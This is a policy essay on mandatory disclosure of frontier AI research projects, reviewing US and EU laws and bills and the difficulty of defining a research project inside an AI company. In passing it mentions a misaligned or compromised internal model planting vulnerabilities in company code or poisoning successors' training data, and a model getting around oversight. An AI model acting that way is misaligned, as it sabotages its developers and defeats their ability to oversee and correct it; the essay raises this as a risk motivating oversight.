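# Mandatory public disclosure of frontier AI research projects: what a law could require and what counts as a project

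## What a disclosure law for AI research would do

A disclosure law for frontier AI research would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to report the purpose of each research effort under way, how much computing power it takes and what data it uses. Most duties in current statutes concern models and their risks, and the public usually learns about a model when a company releases it. By then the research behind it is mostly over, and the company's staff may have been using the model for months.

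*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a commentary on European law, points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a later model, Mythos Preview, as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic did publish benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it, but it chose what to publish and when.

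All these examples come from the companies' own documents and concern models they chose to discuss. A company could also keep a model to itself permanently. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question expected AI companies to keep research-capable models internal, and 20% expected a public release. Twenty forecasts are weak evidence, though the respondents work in the field.

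### How a frontier model is made

Work on a model begins with experiments. Researchers train small models to compare designs, data mixtures and training methods, and keep the ideas that seem likely to work at a larger size. Many of the experiments fail. Meanwhile, staff collect and filter data, and use existing models to generate more.

Pre-training comes next and is the first large run on broad data. A model consists largely of parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pre-training sets them by having the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text and correcting the numbers after each batch of errors. A training run is any continuous or resumed computation that sets or changes a model's parameters. Its size is usually measured in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,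 an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. He describes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, five times GPT-4's figure, as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Runs on this scale take months and occupy a large part of a company's chips.

Post-training covers the later runs that make the pre-trained model useful. In fine-tuning, the model learns from chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A company can derive many models from one pre-trained model and may never release the original. One researcher in the interviews expected companies to hold back their largest models and sell cheaper, distilled versions, which are smaller models trained to imitate the large ones.

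Companies often start using a model internally before post-training has finished. The term "internal use" has a narrow and a wide sense. Pistillo restricts it to models that a company makes available only internally. Charnock and colleagues also count models available to customers when the developer uses them for what they call privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. If an engineer has a publicly available model rewrite the company's training code, that is internal use only in the wide sense. The wide sense suits a disclosure law better, since the effect on the next model is the same whether or not the public has access to the current one.

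Release comes last, usually with a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. The process is less linear than it used to be, because companies now use each model to help build its successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Claude "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude", and Sam Altman of OpenAI on his goal of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". Research automation, the use of AI systems to do parts of AI research and development, is the main reason interest in disclosure has moved from finished models to the work that produces them.

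Developing an AI model takes far more compute than the final training run. Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop AI, including experiments, failed runs and data generation, but not the compute it uses to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample disclosure in which a company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities and 19% for serving customers. The numbers are illustrative, but they give an idea of how much a report on one training run could leave out.

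### Three purposes

People who want companies to disclose their research want it for different reasons, and the reasons call for different information.

The first purpose of a disclosure law is to let the public and the press judge what the companies are attempting. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023), in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, wrote that only the companies know what they are building, and that it is "not democratically legitimate" for them alone to know, even if their executives are careful people. Some insiders agree. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called for transparency about frontier training and internal deployment, arguing that voters and policymakers cannot decide about the pace of AI without information on it. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced his statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

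A reader with this interest needs a plain account of the company's aims and their relative size, including whether it is trying to automate its own researchers and whether that is a side project or most of what it does. Rough figures are enough if they can be compared across companies and years. Charnock and colleagues suggest questions at about the right level of detail: what kinds of task the internal models do, whether they typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. But their questions all concern models already in use, so an ambitious project that has not yet produced a working model would not show up in the answers.

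Timing matters most for early warning to government. Belfield writes that until recently, governments learned about a new cutting-edge model after the company announced it, unless the company had volunteered the news earlier. Testing does not fully solve this, since a model's capabilities often become clear only after training or even after deployment. Planned compute can stand in for capabilities because a company knows before it starts that a training run will be enormous. Belfield would therefore have companies notify the government before a frontier training run, and later perhaps submit a risk assessment covering expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans. A confidential filing that only a regulator or appointed auditor can read is enough for this purpose.

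Two government interventions in 2026 came late, at or after the models' release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers after officials found similar capabilities in it. Controls on release do not cover the months of internal use before it, when, as Charnock and colleagues warn, a misaligned or compromised model could plant vulnerabilities in the company's code or poison the training data of its successors.

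Belfield concedes that advance notice relies on capability continuing to follow compute. If better algorithms let a company get the same result from a much smaller run, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites, a government could receive timely notice of every giant run and still not learn about the most important one.

The third purpose is to supply the measurements that any agreed limit on the pace of research would need. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, brought this purpose to prominence in July 2026. One early copy has 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability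 to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

The letter also contains no definition of pacing, and the measurements depend on the definition. Three groups have since tried to supply one:

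- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, take pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level get built. A regulator would then need capability tests on the best internal models, with dates.
- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, means running research below full speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies spend on it. That requires a figure for research compute.
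- Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, would set thresholds for particular research-automation activities and shift resources elsewhere once a company crosses one. For that a regulator has to know which activities are going on and how far each has got.

Larsen and Dean argue that some account of compute is useful under nearly any of these schemes. They reason that slowing AI development means either cutting an input, such as chips or labour, or imposing a safeguard that makes the inputs less productive. In both cases a company could obey the rule on most of its chips and secretly break it on the rest, so outsiders need to know how all the compute was used. They propose that companies log every workload, sort the workloads by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They admit that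 they lack a crisp definition of capabilities work and have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal. A full account would still be useful without that definition, but a cap on capabilities work would be only as reliable as the sorting.

Measuring the pace of AI research does not seem to commit a government to limiting it, because a government that has the figures can still decide not to act on them. Fist and colleagues take seriously the worry that such measurement prejudges whether there should be a limit. They call pacing a vague term and warn that slower AI could mean slower growth and later cures. Yet transparency about automated research comes first in their list of 23 recommendations, all of which they chose partly because they would be worth having even if the feared acceleration never happens.

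A law written for one of these purposes may serve another badly. For example, confidential notice of a training run does not inform the public, and an annual public statement of aims is too infrequent to be much use as a warning.

### From kinds of openness to registries of models

The idea that a company could be open about some parts of its work and closed about others goes back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), Bostrom asked which forms of openness would be good for the world. In the version published in *Global Policy* in 2017, he described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions", each of which comes in degrees.

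He was most worried about openness in science and source code. If every developer has the same algorithms, the race gets tighter, and the leader loses the option of pausing to make its system safe. For example, if safety work takes six months after everything else is ready, a careful team in a close race would lose the lead to a less careful one by doing that work. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good, so long as it did not give away too much else. He saw openness about capabilities and expected progress as mixed, because it would help governments and societies prepare but might also intensify the competition. He generally welcomed openness about values, goals and governance structures. It should favour projects whose aims many people can accept, and rivals who trust each other's aims have less reason to neglect safety.

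This is the closest the early literature comes to arguing for reporting what research is for. Bostrom noted that the benefits for social planning require knowledge only of "AI projects' plans and capabilities", not technical detail. However, he was considering openness in general, much of it voluntary, and he found it unclear whether openness forced by regulation would speed up or slow down progress. His scheme also works only to the extent that a company can reveal one dimension without revealing the others. An entry such as "reinforcement learning on week-long software tasks" reveals a project's aim but also gives rivals a hint about its method.

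The next proposals applied to models. Hadfield and colleagues wanted governments to register every large generative model near or slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would confidentially report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

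*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, worked the idea out in much more detail. Developers would register models before deployment, review each entry twice a year and group related models into families. The registry would record the compute used in training, retraining and post-training, the amount, type and provenance of the data, a high-level description of the architecture, evaluation results and the model's functions. The authors wanted the registry to help governments understand the technology, enforce rules and develop new ones, and to give them a reason to build up expertise.

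Several of these fields would carry over into a law about research, but the trigger would not. A company that must register a model before deploying it can experiment, train and use the result internally, in the narrow sense, without filing anything, and work that it abandons never enters the register. The register also has no field for what the company is trying to do next, since "functions" describes a model that already exists. McKernon and colleagues looked for precedents in registers of medical devices, radioactive sources and chemicals, including the EU rule that covers any substance made or imported in quantities above one tonne a year. Unlike a substance, a research programme may have changed by the time the next report is due.

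A law that moves the disclosure duty from finished models to the research behind them must specify what a company reports and which reporting unit each filing describes. That unit could be a model, a training run, a computing cluster, a type of activity, a project or the whole company. "Project" is the natural word for research, but efforts inside an AI company share models, code, data and chips, so it is hard to say where one stops. The legislator can't leave the choice of unit for later, because a company told to report the compute used can't give a definite figure until the law specifies whether to count it for a model, a project or some other unit.

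## What current laws and bills make developers report

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that AI companies report very large training runs up to six months before starting them, but the rule never took effect. Most laws and bills since then are triggered by the release of a finished model, and a few apply to companies or data centres. None requires developers to report project by project, although some would collect information that a research register would need.

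### Training runs and computing clusters

The Commerce rule came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which told the department to collect information from AI companies under the Defense Production Act. That act lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey in early 2024 and then announced the proposed rule in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

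According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a company would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same duty would have applied to a company that had or planned to acquire a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations a second. Machines would have counted as one cluster if data-centre links faster than 300 gigabits a second joined them, directly or through other machines.

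At full speed, the smallest reportable cluster would perform the 10²⁶ operations of a reportable run in about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, but one this size would still need only weeks. Under the cluster trigger, the government would therefore have known who could do a run this large before anyone had planned one.

The Bureau would have answered each notice with a list of questions. Companies would have had 30 calendar days to reply, 14 to correct an incomplete answer and seven to respond to follow-up questions. The questions could have covered any ongoing or planned work on powerful general models, who held the model weights (the trained parameters), how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. A company that stopped all reportable activity would have had to confirm this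 for seven more quarters before the duty ended. The Bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and noted that all or virtually all models then in use had needed less compute than its threshold.

This was a good design for early warning because it covered plans rather than results. But the reports went only to the Bureau and had no fixed field for what a run was meant to achieve. Officials could have used the broad question about ongoing or planned work to ask about small experiments or a programme to automate research, but the government would have learned about such a programme only if an official had thought to ask.

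President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and no final rule followed. The revocation withdrew the instruction to collect the information but did not change the Defense Production Act. As long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force, a later administration could probably revive the rule without a new AI law.

### Models in California and the European Union

California's legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its findings mention a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research", but most of its duties concern model releases. The act defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

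California's SB 53 sets the same threshold as the Commerce rule, but it counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that uses 7×10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 5×10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would total 1.2×10²⁶ and fall under SB 53, though neither run alone would have reached the Commerce threshold.

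Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, but it must publish a report on the model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Use by the company's own staff doesn't count as deployment, and neither does giving an outside group access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. The company could therefore use the model for a year to build the next one before it had to publish the report.

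The report itself has little in it about research. Every frontier developer must publish:

- its website and a way to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them

Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers do not have to report compute. The "intended uses" entry comes closest to a statement of purpose, but it describes what customers should do with a product. A company can meet all these requirements with the system card it would probably have published anyway, and it can redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redaction.

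SB 53 covers companies' internal activity in one way, by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Developers must do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. From 2027 the office will produce an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law does not extend that report to the internal-use summaries.

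Even the official who reads a summary would learn about research only as it relates to catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a company's internal models tripled the speed of its research, the summary would cover this only as far as the company thought it contributed to one of those outcomes.

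SB 53's supporters mostly defend it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), calls the law a critical first step and says California will still need to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry of large models.

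From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those would also be good tests for a definition of a research project, but the annual review covers only which developers and models the existing duties apply to and doesn't extend to proposing new things to report.

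Under Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends, which is earlier than anything SB 53 requires about a particular model. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

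But the notice concerns models intended for the European market. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

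These exclusions partly conflict with a rule that can require notice during training. The natural reading is that a company planning to sell a model must give notice early, while a company training one only for its own researchers could argue that it owes none. That argument would be strongest for a model built to automate research, the kind a research register would most need to include.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, European and voluntary rules up to June 2026, concludes that the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. The European Commission can also designate smaller models directly. But these rules cover models and don't give the Commission a general view of the work that precedes them. The EU's training-data summaries and California's training-data law, AB 2013, likewise concern models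 that companies make available.

### Companies in New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Large developers must register with the state from November 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration is by company, so the state will know which companies are building frontier models, whether or not they are about to release one.

The law's other main duty, publishing a safety framework, also applies most naturally to the company as a whole. A framework is a standing document that describes how a company assesses and reduces severe risks and how it secures its models. It covers all the company's frontier models, so work shared between models doesn't have to be divided up. But it describes procedures, which could stay the same whether the company doubled its research on automated AI development or abandoned it.

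Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. Like the California and New York laws, it requires developers to write and publish a framework and to assess and mitigate risks, according to CSIS. The main difference is that Illinois also requires a third-party evaluation, which the other two leave optional. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. These reports cover things that have gone wrong, not ordinary research.

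According to CSIS, these laws look so alike because the most demanding state bills failed and the ones that became law mirror what companies already do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one of the demanding bills, California's SB 1047, in 2024. Frontier developers already published safety frameworks and system cards, so a legislature could make those documents compulsory without inventing a new kind of report. AI companies don't publish lists of their projects with compute figures, so a law requiring a research register would need to define every field from scratch. That probably helps explain why no state has tried to require one.

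### The federal bills of 2026

Of the several disclosure bills Congress has considered this year, H.R. 8094, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would require the information most similar to that in a research register. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* dates the bill to 26 March and lists Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs as its sponsors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would write the detailed requirements.

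FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* reports that the sponsors of H.R. 8094 want companies to disclose summaries of a model's training data, its purposes and unintended consequences, and the computing power used to train it. A research disclosure law would also cover data, aims and compute, but H.R. 8094 applies to models, with documentation due before commercial deployment and continuing afterwards. According to the sponsors' press release, carried by Capitol Releases, the information would go to consumers as well as the FTC. It would help someone decide whether to trust a model for, say, screening job applicants. The compute figure would cover the model's training but not the experiments and abandoned runs that came before it. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

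The AI Systems Transparency Act is also about products. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on 24 September that two senators from each party were introducing it: Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford. The FTC would again be the enforcer. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, companies would disclose what data their models collect, how they protect children and adults, and what they do to prevent misuse or dangerous operation, and would update these disclosures when they released a new model or substantially changed an old one. The bill covers both open and closed models, but its data disclosures concern what a model collects, not what a company used to train it.

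The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the most ambitious of the federal bills, would turn much of SB 53 into federal law. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Developers would publish a report when they deployed a frontier model. Large developers would also send confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later modifications.

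Under the bill, a large frontier developer would have to register before release, because it could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed, which the sponsors call a public registry. The disclosure statement would include only the company's names and addresses, its significant owners and its contact people. The company would not have to describe the model it was developing or the research behind it. It would renew the statement every year, or sooner if a frontier model changed hands.

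The bill also makes companies calculate something close to a total research budget. A developer counts as large if, over 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill counts training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation as development spending. A company near either threshold would have to add up this spending to find out which duties applied, but the bill doesn't require it to publish the total or say what the money was for. A small amendment could add the total to the disclosure statement, which would let outsiders roughly compare the companies' efforts.

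The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover unreleased models, but the government would not regularly receive a list of models in development. It would have to rely on risk summaries, incident reports and licensed outside reviewers, who would refer imminent dangers to the Secretary within 72 hours.

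The sponsors' revisions made some information about internal use less public. Their June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), required each large developer's published framework to cover how it managed catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight. The July bill drops that requirement, although the framework must still explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. The July bill also adds the regular confidential summary to an official, where the draft had only a channel for submitting such reports.

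The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. A state could still try to create a research register, but it would have to argue that the register served a purpose other than transparency about catastrophic risk, which is the main argument for having one.

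Senator Mark Warner's package of 21 July uses two further units. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes its main bill on models, S.5061, as the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release. Companies would give the National Security Agency the model weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before introducing a model into commerce. The bill has no fixed compute threshold and covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security or public safety. It would therefore cover a dangerous model trained with too little compute to meet a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies would also register their frontier models before release in a public registry run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The registry would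 list products nearing the market and would apparently omit any model a company kept to itself.

Warner's other relevant bill, S.5054, would require data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to report their electricity, water and backup power to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish the figures each year. New centres would file estimates at least 180 days before opening. Outsiders can use a site's electricity use to estimate a rough upper limit on how much computing it can do, so this bill would probably make more information about compute public than most of the AI bills would. But the figures would not show how much of the electricity went to training rather than serving customers, or to AI rather than other computing.

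A tax provision in the same bill applies to a data centre with at least one graphics processor if "at least 20 percent" of the facility is used for developing or operating AI. King & Spalding point out that the bill does not define how to calculate the percentage. It could be a share of floor space, chips, electricity or computing hours, and each would give a different answer. A law that required companies to report the share of compute going to each research project would raise the same difficulty for each of a company's projects.

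As of the latest reports, none of these bills had become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the Obernolte-Trahan bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that he hoped for a November hearing and that the parts of his wider AI package could be combined for a December floor vote. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027.

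The executive branch has relied on voluntary arrangements in the meantime. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, invites companies to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These arrangements may let officials examine particular models closely, but companies can decline to take part.

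A proposal from outside government addresses research more directly. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had also endorsed H.R. 8094. The framework would require AI companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. Because this requirement would cover research automation itself, a company could owe a report even if it was not about to release anything. The framework is not a bill and has no legal force.

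### Does any of them list research projects publicly?

The table sets the laws and bills side by side. Several use more than one unit.

| Regime | Reporting unit | Trigger | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule (proposed 2024, never final) | Training run; computing cluster | Run above 10²⁶ operations or cluster above 10²⁰ a second, including plans for the next six months | The Bureau of Industry and Security |
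| EU AI Act (law) | Model | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The Commission receives the notice and publishes a list of models |
| California SB 53 (law) | Model; a company's internal use | Deployment of a model above 10²⁶ operations; every three months for internal use | The public sees model reports; a state office sees internal-use summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (law, main duties from January 2027) | Company | Training compute and company size | The state receives registrations; the public sees safety frameworks, with redactions |
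| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Company | Training compute and company size | The public sees safety frameworks, with redactions |
| H.R. 8094 (bill) | Model | Commercial deployment, under FTC rules | The public and the FTC |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Company; model; a company's internal use | Development by a large developer; deployment of a model; normally every three months for internal use | The public sees a list of companies and model reports; Commerce sees internal-use summaries |
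| AI Systems Transparency Act (bill) | Model | New release or substantial change | Companies disclose, and the FTC enforces |
| Warner's S.5061 (bill) | Model | Introduction into commerce, with access 21 days earlier | The public sees a registry; the NSA gets the model |
| Warner's S.5054 (bill) | Data centre | Power demand of 25 megawatts or more | The public, through yearly federal publication |

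None of these regimes publicly lists research projects. The Commerce rule comes closest in timing because it would have allowed questions about work in progress, but the answers would have gone to officials rather than the public. H.R. 8094 covers the right kinds of information, but only for a model that a company is preparing to sell. The FRONTIER Act has a public list and a trigger that applies during development, but it lists companies rather than projects.

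Under these laws and bills, a developer could run a large research project for a year without having to publish anything that reveals it. Suppose a large frontier developer spends a year trying to automate its own researchers. It runs 400 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each, builds research tools on a frontier model it already uses internally, and releases nothing. The experiments add up to 4×10²⁵ FLOP, but no single one comes near a threshold. Under the Commerce rule, the company would have had to file because of its cluster, and an official might then have asked about the project. California would receive a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment of the internal tools. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company's name would appear on a website, and under S.5054, the electricity use of its data centres would also be published online.

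The claim covers only American and European rules, and other countries may require things that these do not. A single giant training run can also make up most of a project, and a notice about that run would then reveal a good deal about the research. The claim holds best for work that consists of many smaller experiments on shared models and chips, where none of the reported units would identify the whole project.

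## Why a research project is hard to define inside an AI company

If a law told a frontier developer to list its research projects, the company would first have to decide how many it had. An invented company, Acme, shows how much freedom that leaves. In one quarter Acme uses 6.0×10²⁶ FLOP of research compute:

| Activity | FLOP (×10²⁶) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a base model | 2.0 | 33% |
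| Post-training a research agent | 0.6 | 10% |
| Post-training a general assistant | 0.4 | 7% |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.5 | 8% |
| 3,000 small experiments | 1.5 | 25% |
| AI agents doing research | 0.7 | 12% |
| Safety research | 0.3 | 5% |
| Total | 6.0 | 100% |

Both post-training runs start from the base model. One produces a research agent, a system meant to plan and carry out AI experiments, and the other produces an assistant for customers. Synthetic data is training material that Acme's existing models generate. The line for AI agents covers the cost of running existing models as researchers. Any experiments those agents launch are included in the 3,000.

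The pre-training run uses ten times the compute Belfield gives for GPT-4. The average small experiment uses 5×10²² FLOP, which is still 25 times his figure for GPT-2.

### One project or thousands

Acme could truthfully report all of its research as a single project to build its next generation of models. The small experiments help staff choose designs, the synthetic data goes into training, the agents write code for all of this work, and the safety team tests the results.

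Acme could also report two projects, the research agent and the general assistant, because those are the two systems it intends to finish. It would then have to assign the base model to one, both or neither. If Acme counts pre-training in full for each, the agent comes to 2.6×10²⁶ FLOP and the assistant to 2.4×10²⁶, a total of 5.0×10²⁶ for work that took 3.0×10²⁶. A rule for dividing shared compute could prevent the double counting, but it wouldn't settle whether there were two projects.

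A count of seven projects is just as defensible, because each line of the table could have its own budget and manager. Each of the 3,000 experiments also has a question, some code and a result, which is all that many scientists mean by a project. If each experiment counts as a project, and so does each of the other six lines, the total is 3,006.

People use the word "project" for work of all these sizes, so any of the four answers would be honest. But if a rival doing much the same research reported 40 projects, a reader comparing the two filings would mostly learn how each company organises its accounts.

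### What the work shares

Much of the difficulty comes from how companies now build models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* contrasts this with older software, in which engineers used different techniques to target particular capabilities. Pre-training, the most expensive single step, comes before the work that draws out particular abilities, so a company pays for it before committing the model to any one use.

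An AI company can base many efforts on one model. Epoch AI, a research institute, studied the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year from spring 2024. It presumed that five reasoning models, including o1 and o3-mini, started from GPT-4o or its smaller version, and it treated an image generator, a computer-using agent and a search product as updates of GPT-4o. OpenAI could have assigned GPT-4o's pre-training to any of these efforts or called it a separate project.

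Chips are shared too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Anthropic uses four families of chips and does not disclose how it decides how much compute goes to training, research and serving customers. If Acme works the same way, a chip might run a safety experiment in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon.

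Data and code are even harder to assign to a single project because they can be reused. The same set of solved programming problems could train the agent and the assistant this quarter and a new base model next year. An engineer who makes the training code 5% faster helps every run that uses it.

### Runs that branch and merge

Training software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and staff can start a new run from any checkpoint. Suppose a company is five weeks into pre-training when a team takes a checkpoint and, as an experiment, continues training it on a different mixture of data. The experimental run does better than the original, so the company abandons the original and makes the experiment its main run. The company could date the project from the start of pre-training or from the start of the experiment. It could report the abandoned run as a failed project or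 as part of a successful one.

Separate efforts can also merge. Once Acme's research agent works, staff can have it write solutions to hard problems and train the assistant on those solutions. The compute used to build the agent has then also contributed to the assistant, perhaps months after Acme filed a report listing the two separately.

OpenAI concedes that progress in algorithms "can blur the distinction between training phases", but maintains that one can still separate creating a model from later drawing out its abilities. This distinction would let a regulator tell Acme's pre-training from its post-training, but it would help less with the synthetic data or the small experiments, which serve both.

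Projects can also span reporting periods, which adds a smaller complication. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run lasted 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September. Quarterly reporting would have split that run across two filings, and a reader could have mistaken it for two projects.

### Aims that are missing or change

A good deal of research has no aim more specific than finding out what works, which makes it hard for a law to get around the problem of shared resources by defining a project by its aim. Many of Acme's 3,000 experiments would be like this. If a researcher tests whether a different learning rate (the size of each correction during training) makes small models learn faster, the honest statement of purpose is "better models", and Acme could give that same purpose for a thousand entries. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026)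 mentions "ambiguous objectives" and coordination across projects among the features of real research that benchmarks fail to capture.

Other work gets its aim only partway through. OpenAI says that GPT-4 turned out to be good at reasoning in written steps, which motivated the company to develop that ability and create modern reasoning models. It also says nobody could predict which capabilities would appear as pre-training improved. An accurate filing on GPT-4's pre-training could therefore have omitted reasoning models, which became one of its most important results.

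The same thing could happen at Acme on a smaller scale. A team trains a model to fix bugs, notices that the model is good at choosing which experiment to run next, and changes the goal. The staff, code and checkpoint stay the same, but the work has changed from product development to research automation. If Acme files at the start, it reports the old aim. If it files at the end, it can report the new aim for the whole effort or treat the change as the start of a second project.

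### Work that moves between teams and companies

Defining a project by who does the work is also difficult, because the company doing the research may own none of the machines it uses. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned very little AI compute in 2024 and rented it from cloud companies. Microsoft owned the data centres OpenAI used, and also ran licensed OpenAI models for its own products. Epoch AI also reports that SpaceX, which develops its own models, has more recently begun renting data-centre capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google. The owner of a cluster may therefore know little about the research done on it.

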